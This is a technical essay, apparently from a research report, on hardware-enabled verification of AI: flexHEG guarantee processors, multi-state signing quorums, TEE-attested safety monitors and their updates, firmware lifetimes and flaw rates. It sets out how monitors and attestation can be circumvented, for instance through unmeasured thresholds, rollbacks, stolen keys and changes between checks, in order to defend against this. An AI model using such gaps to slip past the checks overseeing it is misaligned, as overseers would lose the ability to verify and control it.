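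For the hardware part of this problem, Apple relies on procedures and witnesses. Its staff take high-resolution images of each node's components before sealing the server and turning on its tamper switch, and several teams check the machine again when it reaches the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) sets out its claims about its controls over the system that prepares these servers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined those claims for the year to 30 April 2026. An accountant's examination may reveal sloppy procedures, but it is weak protection against a secret government order.

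An append-only log keeps old releases, so if researchers find a flaw in one from last year, phones need a separate rule to stop accepting it.

Apple's system now depends on more companies. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run some new AI workloads on Google's cloud with help from Google and NVIDIA. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two senior engineers at Google, write that Intel also contributed. InfoQ (2026) reports that the service is starting as a preview and that Apple is keeping its own servers running alongside it.

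Apple plans to publish all the programs in the Google version too, according to CyberInsider, and to give researchers access to live systems in a special research mode. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* describes the core security model as unchanged. However, more people could probably undermine it now. Apple alone designs the chip and signs the code on its own servers, but other manufacturers sign some of the firmware on the new ones, and a forged report from their hardware could name a genuine release in Apple's log.

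### A processor that enforces rules others can change

Apple alone decides what goes into its log. Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) for cases where no single company or country should have that power. They developed the proposal in 2025 for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work, for example that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, and could block work that breaks a set of rules.

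| Part of flexHEG | Can an update change it? |
|---|---|
| Enclosure and tamper response | No; the response is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely |
| Firmware and rules | Yes, with the required signatures |
| List of signers and number of signatures | Yes; the first keys go in at assembly, and an update can change who approves later ones |
| Time until the next compulsory update | Yes; each update sets it |
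| Fallback rules, in designs that have them | No |

The rules can be changed mainly because AI develops quickly and fixed rules would soon be out of date. The firmware will also have bugs. Petrie and colleagues chose a device over an inspection agency because they think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that every major power would trust with its AI secrets. Requiring several states to sign new rules is meant to stop any one of them from using the device for its own political goals.

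For attestation alone, updates could be voluntary, because the signed claim would show which version produced it. If the device has to enforce new rules, voluntary updates are not enough, because an owner could keep the old rules by not updating. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months.

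Petrie and Aarne describe how an expiring licence could enforce firmware updates. Each licence states a minimum firmware version, and the chip stops working if its firmware is older or its licence runs out. The owner can deliver the licence by any channel, so it also works for chips without an internet connection. However, a three-month licence lets the owner ignore a new minimum version for up to three months. If the chip measures time by counting its own cycles, the owner could also leave the chip idle and save the licence time for later.

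If chips work only with a valid licence, the key used to sign licences must also be protected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such chips and lists tamper resistance and the owner's privacy among the open problems. Anyone who stole the licence key could keep banned chips running, and the licence authority could shut down chips that had broken no rule if it stopped signing licences.

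### Who would be in the quorum?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any new rules, so each has a veto. A smaller share of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the life of the current rules.

If an update's expiry date could not be extended, one state could refuse every new update and let the world's flexHEG chips shut down when the old one expired. A state that had secretly found a way around the protection on its own chips would have a strong incentive to do this, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

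But extensions can be abused too. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, all sign stricter rules, but any two of them can extend the old ones. A and B secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in some of their data centres, while C's chips follow the new rules. The chips with the extension cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring all three signatures for an extension would prevent this, but any one bloc could again shut everything down by refusing to sign.

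Aarne and Petrie offer two other partial remedies. The chips could attest to their firmware version and block any return to an older one, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Alternatively, each state could keep its signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and cannot sign two conflicting updates, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Such a device helps only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere, and they note that proving that someone did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

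A public log might also help, if chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log. The owner of a secret data centre could still show its chips a private copy of the log with the extra entry. To prevent that, the chips would have to require fresh signatures from outside witnesses, and the states would have to agree on the witnesses.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a voting system in which k of n votes are enough to change the rules. A major state would then want at least n − k + 1 votes, so that it could block changes by itself. (They give the number as n − k, but that would leave the other states with k votes, enough to pass a change.) With fewer votes, it would have to accept that the other states could pass rules slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state.

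### Can today's signers limit tomorrow's?

The most direct protection against a harmful update would be a permanent rule about what updates may contain. In David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, the rules would restrict all future rules, so no later update could, for example, make the chips report back to an authority.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple himself, conclude that this is most likely not feasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to check, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update would have to apply those definitions correctly from the first day. They add that the people who have the power to set the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

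Aarne and Petrie consider simpler limits. The chips could allow only updates that relax the rules. Making updates voluntary would have nearly the same effect, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, owners could then refuse security fixes too. The chips could also have permanent fallback rules that always permit small computations, so that no group of states could make them useless by refusing to sign. They warn that a flaw in the fallback rules could not be repaired without the user's cooperation.

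The first set of keys needs protection too, since a chip that leaves the factory with the wrong keys will accept updates from the wrong people. Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If p is the share of devices tested and m is the number of bad devices, the chance of testing at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

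This gives 63% for 1,000 bad devices but only about 10% for 100. Small numbers of bad devices matter because, according to the paper, one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

### Signing keys in an international agreement

Governments that wanted to verify an agreement soon would have to start with existing chips. The manufacturer usually decides which firmware can run on those chips, and Petrie and Aarne expect that adding new functions would require substantial help from the chip designers. A country that relied on such chips would be trusting the company, and probably its government, not to sign a special version of the firmware for their own use.

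Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They do not want an agreement to depend on those features alone. Devices that both sides have examined could record the data passing between chips, and other sensors could measure the power the chips use. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide further checks. If a harmful update made the chips sign false reports, the attacker would also have to make the network traffic and power readings match those reports. They caution that, without much more research, the technical methods can probably be circumvented. They also suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, such as switching chips off.

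Two rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor. In this design, which Aarne and Petrie describe, everything passes through both processors, and the machine locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc would sign firmware only for its own processor, so a harmful update to one would produce a mismatch unless both blocs had agreed to it. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The design would also let either bloc easily stop the machines by deliberately causing a fault in its own processor.

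If a state's signing key leaks, the other states need a way to remove it from the chips. In the flexHEG design, an update can do this by changing the list of signers. But if every signer must approve every update, the chips will accept the removal only if the state that lost the key signs it with the leaked key. That state would probably sign unless it denied the leak or wanted to delay, though it might refuse under coercion. Under a majority rule, the others could remove the key without that state's consent, but they could also exclude a state over a political dispute.

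The signers could agree on an exception before the factories load the first keys. Each state might have a spare key in the chips from the start. A majority could then switch a state from its main key to its spare, but could not remove the state. This would deal with a single theft, unless the thief took both keys. It would not help against coercion, because the same government would control the spare.

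## Can a safety monitor stay verifiable while it is being updated?

The AI company in the example told the auditor that its model always runs behind one particular safety filter. This filter is a safety monitor, a program that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or computing activity and reports or blocks what breaks a rule. The company will probably change the filter more often than a chipmaker changes firmware, to catch new kinds of misuse or to avoid blocking harmless requests. Each time, the auditor has to start accepting the new version and stop accepting the old one, usually while the model keeps running.

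### What a report can show about a monitor

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a monitor ran. The researchers put a public monitor and its settings into a wrapper program, which the TEE measures at start-up. The developer then loads a private AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks). The TEE does not measure the agent, but everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. For a request x and a response r, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with Hash(x, r). Anyone with the public code can then check that this monitor ran before this response. In 210 trials, the researchers altered the monitor's code, the attestation or the response, and the check detected the change every time.

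The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Running the monitor and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents per hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one.

In one test the monitor was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The wrapper called it through another company's online service, so the measurement covered the code that made the call but not the model's weights. That company could have swapped the model without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust such services. An auditor who wants proof of which weights are in use needs a monitor that loads and hashes them inside the TEE.

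The attestation also doesn't show how well the monitor works. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Each unsafe response it missed could still have come with a valid attestation, so the researchers warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

Thresholds and settings are easy to leave out of the measurement. AMD explains that the launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine typically covers its firmware, kernel, initial files and starting processor state, but not files it later reads from disk or downloads. If the monitor reads its threshold from disk, the company could raise it from 0.5 to 0.99 and the launch measurement would stay the same. To prevent this, the measured start-up code can list everything that matters in a manifest and put a hash in the report's 64 bytes of free data:

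manifest = H(code) || H(weights) || thresholds || H(other settings)

report data = H(nonce || public key || manifest)

The start-up code must also stop anyone from changing these items later. *PS-UIE* (2026), a proposal for enforcing this inside confidential virtual machines, notes that a guest can load new modules and programs after launch, so its state can drift from what the tenant approved.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs, shows how hard it is for attestation to cover everything. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a pre-launch review, eight of them high-severity. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*, the system at first accepted whatever firmware version a machine reported. Someone who had compromised a machine once could also reuse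 its attestation indefinitely. Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that undermined users' privacy, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the system, notes that fully verifiable transparency would require all the system's files and programs to be open-source and covered by attestation.

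### Attaching a test result to a version

An attestation can include evidence of quality if the TEE also runs the tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other. The provider loads an encrypted model into the TEE, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the tests, signs the result together with hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes this record in a public log. When the provider later serves the model from a TEE, the TEE hashes the loaded model and stops if the hash does not match the record.

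The same protocol could test a monitor. The auditor would then know that the approved version was running and how well it did on a secret set of examples.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They compressed its weights to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains part of its lower score on a general-knowledge test (51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU).

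| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the processor outside the enclave. Inside the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of GPU inference.

A test result applies only to the version tested, so each updated monitor must be tested again, and a slow test could delay an urgent fix. A test that required 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in this enclave, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

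Other GPU results show lower overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a chat system with negligible overhead for models above 30 billion parameters. Monitors are often much smaller than the models they watch, so their relative overhead may be at the higher end.

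Few customers of the largest AI companies can use any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer attested inference through their ordinary model interfaces. It judged that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two to three years, because the hardware is already in production. Smaller providers such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud already sell attested inference, and Microsoft offers a preview on Azure.

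Microsoft's service also handles updates through a published policy, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), so an update requires a new policy. The auditor should keep the old policies too, or no one will be able to check later which versions were allowed on a given day.

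### Replacing a monitor while the model runs

Schnabl and colleagues leave out key rotation, which a real system would need when one version takes over from another. But their protocol has a useful building block, in which someone checks a TEE's report and then encrypts data to the public key in it. A handover could use it as follows:

1. The auditor, or a wider group of approvers, tests the new monitor and signs its manifest.
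2. The operator starts the new monitor in its own confidential virtual machine while the old one keeps working. The new monitor creates a key pair inside the TEE.
3. The old monitor sends a nonce and receives a report that covers the nonce, the manifest and the new public key. It checks the manifest against the approved list and the firmware against the minimum version.
4. The new monitor checks the old one in the same way. Without this step, the operator could give it a false history.
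5. The old monitor encrypts the key to its logs, and any unfinished cases, to the new public key. It keeps its own signing key and signs the new monitor's public key instead, so that a flaw in the old version cannot expose the new version's signing key.
6. The operator sends some requests to both monitors, compares the results and then switches over completely.
7. The old monitor writes a last log entry that names its successor, and erases its keys. The approvers remove its manifest from the list.

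To protect the logs, each entry can include a hash of everything before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ || entryₙ)

The new monitor continues the log from the old monitor's last hash, so an entry missing at the changeover would break the chain. The operator could still run two successors, each with its own continuation of the log, so the auditor must record the last hash and accept only one successor.

This procedure is suitable for a planned update. If the old monitor has a serious flaw, nobody should rely on it to select its replacement or authenticate its logs. The auditor would have to give the new monitor fresh keys directly. If the auditor had also been collecting the latest hash every hour, an attacker who broke into the old monitor could rewrite at most the last hour of its log without detection. The attacker could still have made it write false entries from the time of the break-in.

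### Approving a hash or approving a signer

The auditor can approve a monitor the same way as firmware, either by its exact hash or by its signer and a minimum version. AMD's SEV-SNP supports approval by signer through an optional identity block, which the guest's owner signs. The attestation report then includes a hash of the owner's key and a security version number for the guest, so the auditor could, for example, accept any guest signed with that key at version 12 or later.

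| Event | List of exact hashes | Signer and minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent bug fix | Fails until someone approves it | Passes immediately |
| A released version has a flaw | Approvers remove its hash | Someone must raise the minimum, which also excludes all older versions |
| The company loosens a threshold | Needs a new approval | Passes if the signer agrees |
| A thief steals the release-signing key | The thief's versions are not on the list | The thief's versions pass |
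| The operator needs to go back to an older, sound version | Possible while its hash is on the list | Possible only if it meets the minimum |

Under the signer rule, a flawed signed release stays usable until someone raises the minimum accepted version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the same weakness in chip firmware.

The signer rule also relies on a higher version number meaning a better version. That is usually true of security fixes but not of threshold changes. Version 13 of a monitor might let through much more than version 12 and still satisfy the rule.

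The auditor could combine the two methods by checking exact hashes for the monitor's weights, rules and thresholds, and checking only the signer and minimum version for the operating system and libraries underneath. If the company patched the libraries every week and changed the rules four times a year, the auditor would approve 4 changes a year instead of 56. But a library can change how the monitor behaves, so the company should not be the only signer.

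### A fix under a monitor that keeps running

A monitor may run for months, and its launch report will still have a valid signature after someone finds a flaw in the hardware it runs on. The report shows only what was true at launch, so the auditor has to send a new nonce and request a new report.

According to AMD, version 5 of its attestation report format makes it easier to compare the vulnerability mitigations that were active when the guest launched with those active now, because it lists them in separate fields. If a mitigation appears only in the second field, the monitor's secrets may have leaked before the mitigation took effect. The safest response is to start a fresh copy of the monitor with new keys.

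The relying party decides how often to check. If the auditor checks every T hours and accepts each result until the next check, a machine that no longer meets the rules can go unnoticed for up to T hours. Frequent checks can be practical because, at Jin and colleagues' figure of 5 milliseconds per check, one computer could verify reports from 10,000 machines in about 50 seconds, although fetching certificates and checking GPUs would add time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that the evidence must be tied to the endpoint that receives the client's data, or a patched machine could supply the evidence for an unpatched one.

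### What happens between two checks

Even with frequent reports, a program could change after one check and return to its approved form before the next, and both reports would look normal. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) describes a solution for very small devices. An added hardware component records when the program memory last changed, and the signed report includes that record. The verifier then learns how long the current program has been in place.

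Their design is for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, which can run code only from a fixed area. An AI server constantly loads new code into ordinary memory, so an auditor would learn little from a single "last changed" time. The design might work for a small, fixed piece of firmware that supervises the rest of the server.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that required firmware has been present the whole time. The limits in the table come partly from their work.

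| Method | What it could show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that makes secure boot impossible to turn off | The chip can run only approved firmware | Vendors have tried this before and left exploitable flaws |
| A hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware | Whether the chip has ever run anything else | Needs new hardware and a counter too large to overflow |
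| Challenges at random times that need a very fast answer | The firmware was present at those moments | Short gaps can fall between challenges; may not work with an isolated network |
| A password or running clock kept in memory since start-up | The machine has had power since then | A restart erases it |
| Electricity meters and other outside sensors | The chip kept operating | Power use alone does not identify the firmware |

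Baker and colleagues suggest using the counter to track clock cycles, so it has to be large. On a chip running at 2 GHz, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years.

For random challenges, let λ be the average number per hour and t the length of a gap in hours. The chance that at least one challenge falls in the gap is

1 − e^(−λt)

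With one challenge an hour on average, the chance that at least one falls within a three-hour gap is 95%, but for a ten-minute gap it is only 15%. More frequent challenges would raise these chances. The answer also has to arrive faster than anyone could restore the approved firmware.

A password in memory is least useful during an update that needs a restart, because the restart erases it just when the firmware changes. The auditor would need fresh evidence of what the system loaded after restarting, and perhaps cameras or meters to cover the minutes in between.

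All of these methods except the outside sensors rely on the chip's reports being true, so they would not help on a Milan server whose root secret someone had extracted. They also show only that the firmware was present, so the firmware must block the AI model from running unless the approved monitor is running too.

### Ten thousand machines

Suppose the company has 10,000 machines, each with its own monitor, when a chipmaker discloses a flaw and releases the fix. The operator can update 500 machines a day, so the work takes 20 days. Each batch counts as updated from the following day. On the first day 10,000 machines are outdated, on the second 9,500, and on the last 500. In total that makes

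500 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 105,000 outdated machine-days

out of 200,000. Suppose also that 40% of the work is sensitive, enough to keep 4,000 machines busy.

| Rule for outdated machines | Capacity lost over 20 days | Sensitive work exposed | Other work exposed | Exposure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop them all at once | 105,000 machine-days (52.5%) | None | None | Immediately |
| Allow 30 days | None | 42,000 machine-days | 63,000 machine-days | After day 20 |
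| Allow only less sensitive work | 18,000 machine-days (9%) | None | 87,000 machine-days | After day 20 |

Under the third rule, no sensitive work can run on the first day because no machine has been updated yet. The outdated machines can do the other 60% of the work, which leaves 4,000 of them idle. The shortage of updated machines shrinks by 500 a day, and from the ninth day there are enough for all the sensitive work.

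The figures for the 30-day rule are based on an operator that spreads sensitive work evenly and starts updating at once. If it instead moved sensitive work to updated machines as they became available, the exposure of that work would fall from 42,000 to 18,000 machine-days, with no loss of capacity. If it waited ten days to start and still met the deadline, total exposure would almost double, to 205,000 machine-days.

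Restrictions on outdated machines work only if someone enforces them. The auditor, or whoever owns the sensitive data, could release the keys to that data only to machines that pass the new check. An outdated machine may still have keys it received earlier, so keys should expire quickly, perhaps within a day.

Stopping every outdated machine makes sense for flaws too serious to allow a grace period. It is harder to justify when the main worry is accidents, because an outdated monitor still catches ordinary mistakes. The operator should never stop only the monitors and let the models continue without them. For most flaws, restricting outdated machines to less sensitive work looks like the best compromise, if the company can tell which work is sensitive.

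### Who should bear the risk of a slow update?

A grace period puts the risk on the people who rely on the monitor, who can't speed up the update, while an immediate stop puts the cost on the company and gives it a reason to hurry. When the company being monitored also runs the update, it should normally bear the cost, because it decides how many technicians to hire and how much spare capacity to keep.

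The company could object that some delays are not its fault. A server maker may take weeks to release a new BIOS, and Intel once published requirements that were too strict. It would be fairer to start the deadline when a fix is available for the company's own machines, and to restrict what those machines can be used for until then. If the company disputes a failed check, it could likewise continue with less sensitive work while somebody investigates.

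A limit on outdated machines that falls every day would give the company less reason to wait than a single deadline. In the example, the auditor could allow 10,000 outdated machines to run on the first day, 9,500 on the second, and so on, and require the company to stop any above the limit. A company that kept to the schedule would lose no capacity. If it started ten days late, it would lose 100,000 machine-days of capacity, which equals the extra exposure the same delay would cause under the 30-day rule.

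The company should not have sole control over the monitor, even if its staff install the updates. In an emergency, it could make the monitor stricter without approval, but it would need the auditor's approval for any change that makes the monitor more lenient. It is easy to tell whether changing a single threshold makes the monitor stricter, but not whether new model weights do, so new weights should always need approval.

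The auditor could also run the monitor on its own hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier would find its own hardware easier to secure, since it could choose the suppliers and control physical access. But the monitor would have access to the company's data and could interrupt its service, so the company would want attestation from the auditor's machines. The auditor would then be responsible for installing fixes on time, and it should bear the cost if its delay stopped the company's work.

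## How long can a chip in service stay trustworthy?

A deadline for installing fixes is useful only while the chipmaker still issues them, and the chipmaker decides when to stop. The chip itself also has limits. Its version counters have a maximum value, its boot code can check only the signature types its designers included, and its root keys are useless once someone has copied them.

### When the fixes stop

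Intel publishes two dates for each of its older processors. On the first, it stops sending updates to the broad market. Some customers may then be able to buy further updates, though not for every processor family. On the second date, the end of the servicing lifetime, all updates stop.

| Xeon generation | General updates end | All updates end |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (Skylake) | 31 December 2023 | To be determined |
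| 2nd (Cascade Lake) | 30 June 2025 | To be determined |
| 3rd (Ice Lake) | 30 June 2027 | To be determined |

Intel launched these generations in 2017, 2019 and 2021, so each gets a little over six years of general updates. The list has no dates yet for the 4th-generation Xeon, launched in January 2023. If Intel supports it for a similar period, general updates would end around spring 2029, but Intel reserves the right to change any date.

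Verifiers find out late that updates have ended, because Intel adds a notice to its reference data only at the first TCB recovery after each end date, and at first only to the early data. If the first recovery after June 2027 came that August, a verifier using the default data would see the notice for the 3rd-generation Xeon a year later, in August 2028, more than 13 months after general updates ended. During the paid period, one provider may also have fixes that another lacks for the same processor, so the auditor has to check version numbers as well as the model.

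Intel may also omit processors past their servicing lifetime from its table of flaws, so a chip with no entry may still be affected.

A chip can also lose its attestation because an online service closes. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down its older SGX attestation service, after many of the processors that used it had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes. Newer processors use a different method. Owners of old machines that relied solely on the closed service could no longer get their attestation reports checked, even if nobody had found a new flaw in the chips.

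Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If a new generation arrives every two years, an accelerator would be useful for that work for roughly five or six years, about as long as Intel provides general updates. It may then do less demanding work for several more years. Petrie and Aarne also expect that AI development after 2030 may run on hardware installed between 2025 and 2030.

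Makers' commitments to support accelerator firmware are less clear than Intel's support dates for processors. Driver support could also end at a different time from support for the board's firmware. It would help the AI company to get both dates in writing before it rents or buys thousands of accelerators.

### When a counter is full

A version counter stored in fuses uses up one bit with each increment, so a 32-bit counter can raise the minimum version to 32 at most, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*. The recommended layout stores each bit three times and counts it as set if any copy is set, because a fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1.

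The table assumes that the maker raises the minimum twice a year, about as often as Intel runs recoveries, and that each step uses one bit. The sizes come from CHIPS Alliance's specification and fuse layout, and from Microchip's *Holding Registers*.

| Counter | Steps | Years until full |
|---|---|---|
| Optional component counters in a sample Caliptra configuration | 8 | 4 |
| A 32-bit counter | 32 | 16 |
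| Caliptra's main firmware | 128 | 64 |
| A Microchip root of trust | 255 | About 127 |

An eight-step counter could run out while the accelerator is still at the frontier, but designers can provide more bits. CHIPS Alliance expects counters to run out rarely because a release can have a higher version number without raising the minimum version stored in the fuses. This uses fewer steps, but the chip still accepts the older release until the minimum rises.

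When the counter is full, the chip still rejects releases numbered below the maximum, but it can't exclude any more. An operator could therefore go back from a corrected release to a flawed one if both had the highest number. For components with their own counters, the specification also requires the release's version number to fit within the counter, so a later fix could not get a higher number, and a verifier would have to recognise it by its measurement.

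Mistakes can use up a counter early. Suppose a maker released version 3 of a component but set both its version number and the minimum to 30. The chip would permanently lose 27 extra steps, leaving two on a 32-bit counter, and every later release would need a number of at least 30. The counter also doesn't reset when the chip is resold, so anyone buying used accelerators should ask how many steps are left.

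### A signature check that nobody can replace

Most chips check firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key and sign forged firmware. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but a chip with these algorithms in its read-only boot code will keep them for as long as it runs.

If a chip's boot code checks an elliptic-curve signature on the bootloader, updating the bootloader to require quantum-resistant signatures on all later firmware would not stop an attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures. The attacker could replace the bootloader with one that skips the new checks, and the boot code would accept it. On a chip that derives keys from version numbers, as AMD's server processors do, the attacker could also give the forged bootloader the highest version number and obtain the root secret.

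Designers therefore have to include the new algorithms before fabrication. Intel (2026) reports that it introduced its first quantum-resistant microcode checks in PCs in 2023 and in servers in 2024, starting with the Xeon 6 models with P-cores. The 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons apparently lack them. Intel aims to use quantum-resistant algorithms throughout all its new platforms by 2030.

Intel's current attestation uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature. Someone with a quantum computer could calculate a private attestation key from its public key and forge reports without touching the machine, even if the machine's microcode check still worked. They could also backdate the forged reports. To protect its records, the auditor could put a hash of every report in a public log as soon as the report arrives, since known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken ECDSA.

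Caliptra has added quantum-resistant signature checks in stages. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists LMS, a signature scheme built from hash functions, for early versions and ML-DSA-87, a newer standard, for a later one. Caliptra's specification first appeared in March 2024, and version 2.0 followed in July 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024).

In Caliptra's fuses, one hash covers both an elliptic-curve key and either an LMS or an ML-DSA key (CHIPS Alliance). A design that requires both signatures is safe as long as one of the two algorithms remains unbroken, which is useful because researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in the newer algorithms. The fuses also have room for several key hashes, each with its own key type, so a maker might be able to switch from LMS to ML-DSA after shipping, but only if the read-only code supports both from the start.

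Quantum-resistant keys take up more space than elliptic-curve keys. According to Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, an ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a large elliptic-curve key. Microchip suggests storing a hash of the key instead. Caliptra's hash is 48 bytes, and the full key can arrive with the firmware.

### How long do root keys stay secret?

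No maker can say how long a root key will stay secret. After TEE.fail, the researchers built a bot that signed false reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025.

Intel knew about this key because the researchers had used it in public. Even then, revocation depended on each verifier getting the new list. A sample checking tool that came with the bot used an old stored copy of the list, so it kept accepting the false reports.

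### A simple model of exposure

The risk from fixable flaws depends on how often fixes arrive and how soon verifiers demand them. Suppose that fixes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year, and that verifiers start enforcing each one after d years. At any moment, the unenforced fixes are the ones from the last d years. On average there are rd of them, and the chance that there are none is e^(−rd). The chance of at least one is therefore

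1 − e^(−rd)

| Fixes a year | One-month delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 15% | 39% | 86% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% | 98% |

If fixes became twice as frequent, verifiers would have to halve their delay to keep the same exposure.

The model can be tested against Intel's history. Recoveries have averaged about two a year, but only four of the five between February 2024 and February 2026 affected the 4th-generation Xeon, which suggests a rate of about 1.6 a year for that processor. With a one-year delay, the model predicts that at least one fix would be unenforced 80% of the time. On the actual dates, if Intel's present 12-month delay had applied throughout, a verifier using default data would have had at least one unenforced fix for that processor every day from February 2024 to February 2027. The model's figure is lower because Intel releases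 fixes fairly regularly, with fewer long gaps than the model assumes.

The model does not distinguish between a flaw that crashes a machine and one that exposes its keys. It shows how often a verifier would accept a machine that lacks a fix, but not how many machines lack one.

Each recovery usually covers several flaws. Intel counts 31 flaws in its own confidential-computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, about 10 a year, and 55 in AMD's, about 18 a year. Intel found 26 of its 31 internally, and AMD found 36 of its 55. These figures come from a report that promotes Intel's products, and a company that searches harder will report more flaws. Intel also counts no flaws in its memory encryption since 2023, presumably because it considers attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope.

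### Flaws that no update can fix

Unfixable flaws accumulate over a chip's life. If 5% of the unbroken designs are broken by such a flaw each year, the share still unbroken after t years is 0.95ᵗ, or about 60% after ten years. The 5% is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular figure.

Researchers have used software attacks to extract permanent secrets from two of the five generations of AMD's server processors, Naples in 2019 and Milan in 2026. The five generations had been on the market for a combined total of about 20 years, counting each one until such an attack, or until October 2026 if there was none. Two breaks in that time suggest a rough rate of 10% a year for each design. At that rate, only 35% of designs would remain unbroken after ten years.

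Two events are too few for a reliable estimate. With standard statistical methods, the plausible range is about 1% to 35% a year, and that assumes the designs are independent, although AMD's generations have much in common. The count also leaves out secret attacks and physical ones. TEE.fail, a physical attack, has already broken current Intel and AMD processors, which matters if the auditor has to worry about someone opening the servers.

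### Is AI finding firmware flaws faster?

AI tools could speed up the discovery of flaws, but there is still little public evidence of this from firmware. Google used Gemini in its review of Intel's TDX module, and in Intel's report, Andrés Lagar-Cavilla of Google Cloud credits AI tools with helping to find flaws in features such as live migration. It is unclear how many of these flaws the reviewers would have found without AI. Intel's comparison with AMD ends in 2025, so it can't show whether flaws were found faster in 2026.

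The number of flaws still seems likely to rise. Attackers could also use these tools to work out more quickly which flaw a fix corrects. That would make long grace periods more dangerous even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

Finding more flaws is good if the chip's maker finds them first and verifiers quickly require the fixes. Read-only code can't be changed after fabrication, so the maker has to run flaw-finding tools on it before the chip is made.

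### Ways to make a chip last longer

| Measure | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller boot code | Flaws in read-only code | Fewer functions in the part that attackers cannot change |
| Formal verification | Design errors before fabrication | Specialists, computing time and a precise specification |
| Replaceable security module | Leaked module keys and outdated algorithms | Extra hardware, and supervision of every replacement |
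| Hardware from several makers | A break in one maker's design | Separate updates, tests and reference data for each |
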